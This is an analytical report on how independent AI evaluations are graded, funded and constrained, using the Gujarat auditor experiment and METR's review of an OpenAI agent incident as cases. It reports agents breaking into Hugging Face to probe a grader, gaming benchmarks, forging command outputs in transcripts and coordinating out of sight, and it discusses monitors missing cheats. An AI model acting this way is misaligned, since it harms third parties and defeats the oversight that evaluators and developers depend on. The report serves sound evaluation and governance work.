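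It still approved the two faulty conversions described earlier, one of which revealed the answer in a comment. The attack campaign exposed both, even though the attacker was the same model. The attacker had a different task, and the real grader decided whether each attack worked, so the result did not depend on the model's judgement. Any fault that Claude Opus 5.5 could not recognise in any of its three roles could have gone undetected.

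The symbolic-link error in two other conversions affected seven attempts by GPT 6.1 Sol and none by Claude Sonnet 5.5. This is only one error, but it suggests that a model from another developer can expose faults by working differently, even if its judgements are much the same.

In SplitBench, transcript review informs people but does not determine the verdict. Reviewers can read the relay's trusted log of requests to the model as well as the agent's transcript. Hamin and Edelman likewise recommend using AI transcript tools to extend human review.

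This rule may let a cheating run keep its pass until someone reviews it. But automatic penalties would punish many honest runs. At BenchShield's false-alarm rate of 7.5%, 1,000 runs that include ten cheats would produce about 74 false alarms and at most ten correct ones. A person can check the flagged runs much faster than all 1,000. The person should also read a random sample of the unflagged runs, since the monitors in ImpossibleBench missed at least a third of the cheats on bug-repair tasks.

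### When an AI grader is good enough

The main reasons to use AI graders are scale, cost and consistency. When Anthropic searched for further incidents, Claude reviewed 9.2 million transcripts, more than any team of people could have reviewed. However, Claude was checking models from its own developer, so a second search by an unrelated model would have made the result more convincing.

AI grading is cheap and fast. In Rao and Callison-Burch's study, each language model gave about 5,000 verdicts for roughly $2 to $20 and took between 14 and 105 minutes. At one minute per verdict, a person would take about 83 hours. Jev did the same work in 29 seconds for six cents. Passing only Jev's uncertain cases to a language model saved money but raised accuracy by at most 2.7 percentage points over the best single judge, because the language models were mostly wrong on the same cases.

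AI graders are more consistent than tired or hurried reviewers, but they can repeat the same mistakes. On one set of assistant replies, the three main language models in Rao and Callison-Burch's study matched the human scores 39–55% of the time, while always giving the same score would have matched them 60% of the time. The models did better on yes/no criteria, with 70–80% accuracy.

Human labels are imperfect too. When Rao and Callison-Burch compared each rater's essay scores with the average of the other raters' scores, the two matched only 51% of the time. In security tests, evaluators can often avoid this problem by planting breaches themselves, so they know the right verdict in advance.

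An evaluator can reasonably rely on an AI grader under these conditions:

- A program decides whatever it can decide exactly, such as whether a file left the mock mail service. The AI grader handles only the rest.
- The criteria are factual yes/no questions, with a separate answer for protections that the run never tested.
- The grader comes from a different model family than the tested system. If the evaluator compares several systems, it checks the grader's error rate on each of them, as Kim and colleagues advise.
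- People have labelled enough breaches to measure how many the grader misses. With 100 known breaches and a miss rate near 10%, the margin of error is about six percentage points.
- The evaluator chooses a second grader by how rarely it misses the same labelled breaches as the first. A different brand name is poor evidence of that.
- People settle disagreements between graders and also check a random sample of cases where the graders agree, because a shared miss looks like agreement.
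- The evaluator fixes the grader's version and prompt before the run, and repeats the calibration when either of them or the type of task changes.

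## Who appoints, pays and can overrule an outside evaluator

A developer can shape an outside evaluator's result through the contract, even if the evaluator guards its fixtures, runs its grader on a separate machine and picks unrelated AI judges. The developer usually decides who does the evaluation, what they see, how long they have and what they may publish. It can use each of these powers to make the report more favourable without anyone writing anything false.

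### Seven levers

The table uses the email assistant as its example. The last column gives a contract term that would limit each lever.

| Lever | How it can bend a true report | Term that limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | The developer hires the evaluator whose methods tend to find least | Someone else chooses, or draws a name from a qualified pool |
| Payment | An evaluator that lives on the developer's fees calls a weakness "moderate" where another would call it "serious" | A third party pays a fee fixed in advance |
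| Access | The evaluator can send the assistant messages but can't read its logs, and truthfully reports seeing no leak | The report lists every request that the developer refused |
| Scope | The evaluator tests message bodies and leaves out attachments | The evaluator sets the questions, or publishes those it could not ask |
| Time | The evaluator stops after four days, before it finds the attack that works | A minimum period, with the actual period in the report |
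| Approval of publication | The developer removes the one example that shows how bad a leak was | The developer can remove only named kinds of secret, by a deadline |
| Renewal | An evaluator hoping for more work drops its doubtful findings | A fixed term, and a public notice if the developer ends it early |

A developer that chooses its own evaluator can substantially weaken the evaluation, even when every candidate is honest. In an invented example, five evaluators would find a certain weakness with probabilities of 90, 80, 70, 60 and 50%. An evaluator drawn at random would find it 70% of the time. If the developer picks the most lenient one, the chance of missing the weakness rises from 30% to 50%. The developer may do this unintentionally, by preferring the evaluator that was quickest and caused the least trouble last time.

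Time similarly affects what an evaluator finds. If a weakness takes ten working days to find on average, and the evaluator is equally likely to find it on any day, the chance of finding it is about 33% within four days and 86% within 20. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to examine Astra before its release. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, SecureBio received four and narrowed its assessment. Under AEF-1, a voluntary standard for the conditions of an evaluation, 20 business days or more are often necessary.

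Outsiders know about the shortfall because SecureBio had adopted AEF-1, which calls for evaluators to disclose their working conditions and conflicts of interest. Disclosure helps readers judge how far to trust a clean result, but it doesn't give the evaluator another 16 days. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies AI capabilities, told NPR that evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release.

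Evaluators accept such terms because they have little to bargain with. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said in the same report that the companies "have all the bargaining power". Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC (2026) that an auditor worried about renewal might ask after an unfavourable report, "Is my business going to dry up?"

The developer still needs the power to correct factual errors before publication and to remove details that would help an attacker. It can also overrule the evaluator's advice and release the system, as NIST's rules allow. Unlike editing the finding, overruling the advice leaves the finding on the record for others to read.

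### What counts as independent

Inspectors of boilers, lifts and pipelines have an international standard for this, ISO/IEC 17020. Its 2012 edition sorts inspection bodies into three types:

- Type A is a third party. It may not design, make, supply, install, buy, own, use or maintain the kind of item it inspects, and it may not belong to a company that does.
- Type B is a separate, identifiable part of an organisation and inspects only for that organisation. Its inspectors stay out of design, production and the other activities on the list.
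- Type C belongs to an organisation that does some of those things, and it may inspect for outsiders too. It has to divide responsibilities internally, and normally the same person may not both make and inspect an item.

By analogy, a nonprofit that only tests models would be close to Type A. A developer's own test team with a separate reporting line would be Type B. A consultancy that sells help with installing a model and also evaluates it would probably be Type C, if different people do the two jobs.

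The types are a useful scale of how separate an evaluator is from the product, but they don't cover most of the ways a company can influence its evaluator. A Type A body can be paid by the company it inspects. The standard requires it to identify and manage financial pressure on its judgement, but it may still depend on that company for next year's work. A field experiment in India tested the effect of removing that dependence.

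### The Gujarat experiment

The Indian state of Gujarat requires many polluting factories to commission a yearly environmental audit and submit it to the state's pollution regulator. The auditors were licensed third parties, but each factory chose and paid its own. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) worked with the regulator to change that arrangement for about half of 473 factories, chosen at random.

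For the treated factories, the researchers made four changes over two years:

1. They assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
2. They paid auditors from a central pool, at a fixed rate.
3. They sent engineers from technical colleges to repeat a random share of the auditors' measurements at the same spot. Auditors knew that these back-checks could happen.
4. In the second year, they also paid auditors partly according to how well their readings matched the back-checks.

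Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of untreated factories exceeded the limit for particulates, which are fine particles in the smoke. Back-checks at some of these factories showed that the true figure was 59%. The auditors' readings clustered just below the legal limit, as one would expect if they were writing down whatever number would pass.

Under the new system, in which someone other than the factory chose the auditors, paid them and checked their work, auditors were about 80% less likely to report a factory as compliant when it wasn't. This also held for auditors who worked under the old and new systems at once, so better auditors can't explain the difference.

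The treated factories' emissions then fell by 0.21 standard deviations relative to those of the other factories, mostly because the worst polluters cut back. This is the most valuable part of the result, because an evaluation should make the product safer as well as describe it correctly.

The researchers introduced random assignment, central payment and back-checks together, so the experiment cannot show how much of the improvement came from each. The accuracy bonus began later, which makes its effect slightly easier to separate from the others.

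### What carries over to AI

Paying evaluators from a central fund is the easiest part to copy. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, propose that leading developers each contribute 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI, roughly $10 million to $50 million per company at the spending levels they use. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. Assessors would rotate after a set period and have a protected channel for reporting interference.

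Miles Brundage of AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing, describes a rule with the same effect: "auditees can pay but not select". According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), AVERI refuses cash from frontier AI companies and their executives but accepts credits for using several companies' models. How well the rule works depends on who selects the assessor, because a committee appointed by the developers could favour lenient assessors just as a single developer could.

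Random assignment is harder because it needs a pool of interchangeable evaluators. Gujarat had many auditors who could measure smoke. Andrew Freedman, who runs the policy nonprofit Fathom, told NPR that a few dozen organisations worldwide evaluate AI, and far fewer will be able to test a model's skill at hacking or biology. A draw among three qualified evaluators would still take the choice away from the developer, but one or two of them may have ties to that developer.

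Back-checks carry over well to measurements but poorly to judgements. A second team can repeat a sample of the first team's runs on the same version of the model and check whether the rates agree within the margin of error. If an evaluator skews ten results and each has a 20% chance of a back-check, the chance that at least one is checked is about 89%. A second team can't repeat a conclusion such as "the remaining risk is acceptable" this way. It also won't discover what the first team left out if both work from the same list of questions.

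The biggest difference between the two fields is that an AI developer can choose the question its evaluator answers, whereas the law defined the quantity that Gujarat's auditors misreported. Paying an AI evaluator from a central pool removes a reason to lie, but even an evaluator who reports true numbers still works within the scope, access and time that the developer sets.

The fall in pollution may not carry over to AI either. The factories reported to a regulator that could punish them, and they knew how to reduce their emissions. A developer whose model does badly in an evaluation may face no penalty for releasing it, and may not know how to fix it.

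### METR and Redwood's review of the Hugging Face incident

The review of the July incident at OpenAI shows that an evaluator can work without the developer's money while the developer still controls much of the review. Two METR employees and a Redwood Research employee under contract to METR spent six days at OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms of the review in unusual detail.

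OpenAI set the study period as 26 June to 13 July. It explained that agents first gained administrator access to its package service on 26 June and made their last meaningful attack on Hugging Face on 13 July. The reviewers' own analysis supported the end date. But the period left out the message boards that agents had been using since May and their later break-in to OpenAI's own systems.

METR and OpenAI narrowed the review further by agreeing on seven questions, which covered which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and why, whether they hid their actions or worked together, and whether the benchmark itself contributed. OpenAI had asked for the last one. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and the quality of OpenAI's investigation and repairs. The review period included 27 June, when staff let a suspicious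 run continue, but the review did not cover that decision. OpenAI's own report covers events before and after the attack, as Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, but for much of that story readers have only OpenAI's account.

Access and time visibly affected the findings. OpenAI first planned a single two-day visit, then invited the reviewers back twice.

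| Visit | Transcripts available | What the reviewers learned |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80 that OpenAI had selected, then about 200 more | Too little to draw confident conclusions |
| 5–6 August | The same 285 or so | The set contained only about 30% of the relevant activity |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 in all, most of them from a simple search | Some agents had faked the output of their own commands |

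The last finding matters to anyone who relies on transcripts, because more than 7% of those the reviewers examined contained at least one command whose recorded output an agent had forged. The forgeries they found were small tests and easy to spot. If the review had ended after the first visit, METR could have published an accurate report that did not mention them.

OpenAI deserves credit for the extra visits. It also raised the reviewers' limit on model use tenfold, and its researchers answered questions during a busy period, but the reviewers had no right to any of this. They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves or query the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had deactivated and made inaccessible to its own researchers too. The Decoder reports that METR had said in July that a full investigation might take weeks or months and should trace the misbehaviour back to training,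 but the seven questions did not cover training.

The reviewers also depended on OpenAI for their main tool. They had far too much text to read themselves, so they gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the incident. METR acknowledges that it would have struggled to tell whether the model was misleading them. OpenAI supplied the model through about $400,000 in free credits. A competitor's model would have been a better check, but OpenAI would probably have refused to share its confidential transcripts with a competitor.

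OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the final text except the general scope and terms of the work. It limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30, down from more than 100 in the private version, and METR paraphrased some of the others. METR states on the cover that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing else that was important to the conclusions. This is useful because it gives readers the evaluator's opinion of the cuts without revealing what was cut.

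METR admits in a footnote that it did not want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and that this concern "impacted judgment calls" during drafting and redaction. It stands by its substantive conclusions. Readers can't tell which decisions the concern changed, but few auditors in any field would admit to such an influence.

The review still produced findings that OpenAI might not have chosen to publicise. In most early accounts, the agents broke into Hugging Face to steal answers. According to METR, they had worked out within hours how to generate a valid answer for any task. In METR's account, they attacked mainly to learn how the grader worked, because they wrongly believed it would check their transcripts and reject answers obtained by cheating. METR also discussed the agents' instructions, which Forlini found missing from OpenAI's report.

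### Free of fees but not of favours

METR's funding comes from donations by foundations and individuals and a small contract with the European AI Office. It takes no money from AI companies, but it accepts free use of their models. It can't accept donations made by employees of frontier developers or at their direction. In August 2026, METR's *Updates* reported around $71 million in new funding commitments over six months, which makes it hard for any developer to leave METR short of money.

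The $400,000 in free credits that METR used in six days at OpenAI equals about 3% of the $13.6 million that, according to CNBC, it received in contributions in 2024. METR could now afford to buy that much use of a public model, but it can't buy access to an unreleased model or to a company's records unless the company agrees to sell it.

In a disclosure quoted by NPR, METR acknowledged that its work with non-public models and its free computing power give it an incentive to stay on good terms with AI companies. It also disclosed that it shares a research centre with some of their staff, and that some people on the project in question had close personal relationships with company employees. It has since adopted a conflict-of-interest policy that weighs the skills a project needs against possible bias.

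Strict rules on personal ties would exclude many of the people who can do the work. Robin Bloomfield, who has assessed nuclear safety and founded the consultancy Adelard, told NPR that experts' careers will probably have crossed. A sensible rule would bar anyone who holds shares in the developer or hopes to work there soon, and require the evaluator to disclose weaker ties.

METR's publication terms vary by project. Its first Frontier Risk Report, in 2026, covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR, each company received a private report and then had a say over which non-public evidence METR could use. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) states that the public version still concluded that agents inside these companies plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run on their own without people knowing.

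Covering four companies at once probably helped, because a company that refuses to join a shared report is more likely to be noticed than one that declines a private review. A company also has a harder time demanding special treatment when the evaluator can point to what the other three accepted.

### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026, the two developers at the centre of the summer's incidents promised to go further by embedding outside evaluators. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made the commitment for his company, and Sam Altman made it for OpenAI on 12 September. An embedded evaluator can look at training, internal use and near misses as well as finished models.

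Within days, Anthropic announced the first such arrangement with the consulting firm Accenture. Staff from Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will test safeguards and assess whether models behave in line with human values. CNBC quotes Anthropic as saying that it will pay Accenture directly because the work is urgent, but that long-term funding "should come from pooled or government sources". Anthropic also acknowledged that no standards exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. It was talking to METR and other nonprofits about pilots that the nonprofits would fund themselves.

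Accenture has other reasons to keep Anthropic happy. In December 2025, Anthropic announced that the two companies would form a business group to help large companies adopt Claude, and that about 30,000 Accenture staff would be trained on Claude. Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025) reports that Accenture had announced a similar partnership with OpenAI a few days earlier. A damaging finding about Claude could therefore cost Accenture sales as well as the evaluation contract.

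Koivula and Tlaie cite the best-known precedent, Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from Enron while auditing its accounts, and overlooked signs of fraud when reporting them might have lost it a valuable client. The comparison with Accenture is only about the incentive, since nothing suggests that Faculty's staff have hidden anything. On the ISO scale, the arrangement looks like Type C, and it would need at least a barrier between Faculty's evaluators and the people who sell Claude. NPR reported that the companies' press releases did not address the conflict.

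OpenAI took longer, saying on 9 October that it was still finalising contracts with outside assessors and would give details in the coming weeks. By then, it was in a public dispute over how its staff had dealt with outsiders.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face incident, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during its review.

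Korbak says OpenAI told him it was dismissing him because of how he had communicated with METR. Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces a post in which he says he received no details and nothing in writing, and that "talking to METR was my job". He believes the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni says OpenAI told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations, and he denies sharing any of the company's intellectual property.

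The three also published a letter to OpenAI's safety leadership. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* summarises their defence. They say they coordinated with board members and senior executives about their outside contacts, and that they were not the source of a press leak about OpenAI's new model designs. They also say Wang opened a sensitive email by accident and told an executive about it. They asked OpenAI to keep its promise on embedded evaluators and not to use the dismissals as a pretext for abandoning it.

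OpenAI rejects this account. In a statement quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it said an investigation found that the three had broken clear policies on sensitive information. It called this a "significant breach of trust" that went beyond what their letter described, and denied that raising safety concerns played any part in the firings. OpenAI also said it agreed with the letter's recommendations and remained committed to embedding outside assessors. It did not say what information the three had mishandled, explaining that it keeps employment matters private.

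Outsiders can't tell who is right. OpenAI may have evidence that it can't fairly publish, and the researchers can't easily disprove an accusation that OpenAI hasn't specified. The dispute matters for evaluation whoever is right, because outside evaluators learn much of what they know from employees. METR's reviewers spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth, and needed their help to discover how the first sets of transcripts had been put together. If employees think they could lose their jobs for speaking frankly, they will answer only what the evaluator asks. Balesni says former colleagues have told him they are afraid to speak.

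On 22 October, after the dismissals, METR announced that one of its employees and one from Redwood had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal system for monitoring agents and had found several new vulnerabilities. OpenAI had evidently not cut METR off, although the work may have begun before the dismissals.

A written contract could prevent much of this uncertainty. It should specify which employees may talk to the evaluator and about what, and protect anything they say within those limits. If the developer removes one of these employees during an evaluation, the evaluator should be able to tell readers. The developer could still dismiss someone who really had leaked secrets.

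### Deeper access against the risk of capture

The argument for embedding evaluators in a company is that outsiders see too little. An evaluator that gets a finished model for four days can't discover that agents have been passing notes to one another since May, or that staff dismissed an early warning. METR's three-week exercise at OpenAI, and a similar one at Anthropic in March, found faults in monitoring systems that no test of a released model would have revealed. An embedded evaluator also doesn't have to wait for an invitation after an incident, when the company has the most reason to control what outsiders see.

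Capture occurs when an evaluator gradually comes to share the interests and outlook of the company it assesses. Embedded staff spend time with the people whose work they judge, pick up their assumptions about which risks are normal, and may hope to join the company. They also have more to lose, because one unwelcome report could end access that took months to arrange. A contract can easily include NIST's rule that assessors may not become advocates for the organisation they serve, but compliance is hard to check.

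Deep access also creates a security risk. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys earlier in the year and later probed its systems. The key was for public models, and METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive. An evaluator with standing access to several developers' unreleased models would be a far more attractive target. This is another reason to prefer read-only access through the developer's own machines.

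Deeper access is probably worth the risk, because shallow evaluations fail more often and their failures are harder to notice. But the organisation that evaluates from the inside shouldn't also provide the final check on that work. A developer could host embedded staff from one evaluator for a fixed term, such as a year, while a second evaluator with no staff on site repeats a sample of their tests and reads their unedited reports. This resembles Gujarat's back-checks and gives the embedded staff a reason to report what they see.

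The contract also has to let embedded staff publish their findings. An evaluator who has full access but cannot report publicly is a consultant to the developer. Their work may well make the product safer, but it gives outsiders no evidence.

### What laws and pledges require

Developers have accepted most of these arrangements voluntarily. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, and a voluntary Code of Practice (2025) describes one way to comply. Developers that sign the code agree to appoint qualified independent external evaluators in addition to their own. They don't have to if the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one already assessed, or if an early search finds no one suitable. Developers give any available external reports to the EU's AI Office as far as confidentiality allows, and the evaluators control the publication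 of their own findings.

The exception for a failed search is reasonable while evaluators are scarce, but it gives a developer little reason to offer attractive terms. If an evaluator turns down a job because it allows only four days, the developer could cite that refusal as part of the evidence that nobody suitable was available.

NPR reported around the end of September that no law in the United States required outside evaluation, though Illinois SB 315 may be an exception. On 29 September, six technology companies signed a voluntary, one-page White House accord that asks each of them to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". CNBC reports that funding, access and reporting remain unsettled, so a company could satisfy the accord with an evaluator that it chose and paid, and whose reports it edited.

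California has begun to regulate AI evaluators. In September, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent verification organisations, and AB 1405, which creates a state register of AI auditors. Anthropic and OpenAI supported both. In the model Fathom has promoted since 2025, a government licenses these organisations to test whether AI companies meet safety criteria. The FRONTIER Act, a bill before the US Congress, contains a similar provision. Freedman argues that without government oversight, evaluators would depend on the large developers for revenue and start "rubber-stamping" their work.

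The next table compares these rules with arrangements that people have tried or proposed. It leaves out the US state laws.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the evaluator | Who pays | Who sees the findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | The developer | The code leaves this open | The AI Office, and the public if the evaluator publishes |
| White House accord | The company | Open | Open |
| Anthropic and Accenture | Anthropic | Anthropic | No settled standard |
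| METR and Redwood at OpenAI | OpenAI, by invitation | METR's donors, with free credits from OpenAI | The public, after OpenAI's redactions |
| Koivula and Tlaie's fund | The fund | Developers, through the fund | Left to future standards |
| Gujarat's treated factories | A random draw | A central pool | The state regulator |

Only the arrangements in the last two rows take the choice of evaluator away from the company under evaluation, and only Gujarat's has had a trial. A licence or register can keep out incompetent evaluators, and the state can withdraw the licence or registration of one that cheats. But Gujarat's auditors were already licensed when they passed most of the factories that broke the limit. If developers can still choose among licensed evaluators and pay them directly, strict evaluators may get no clients.
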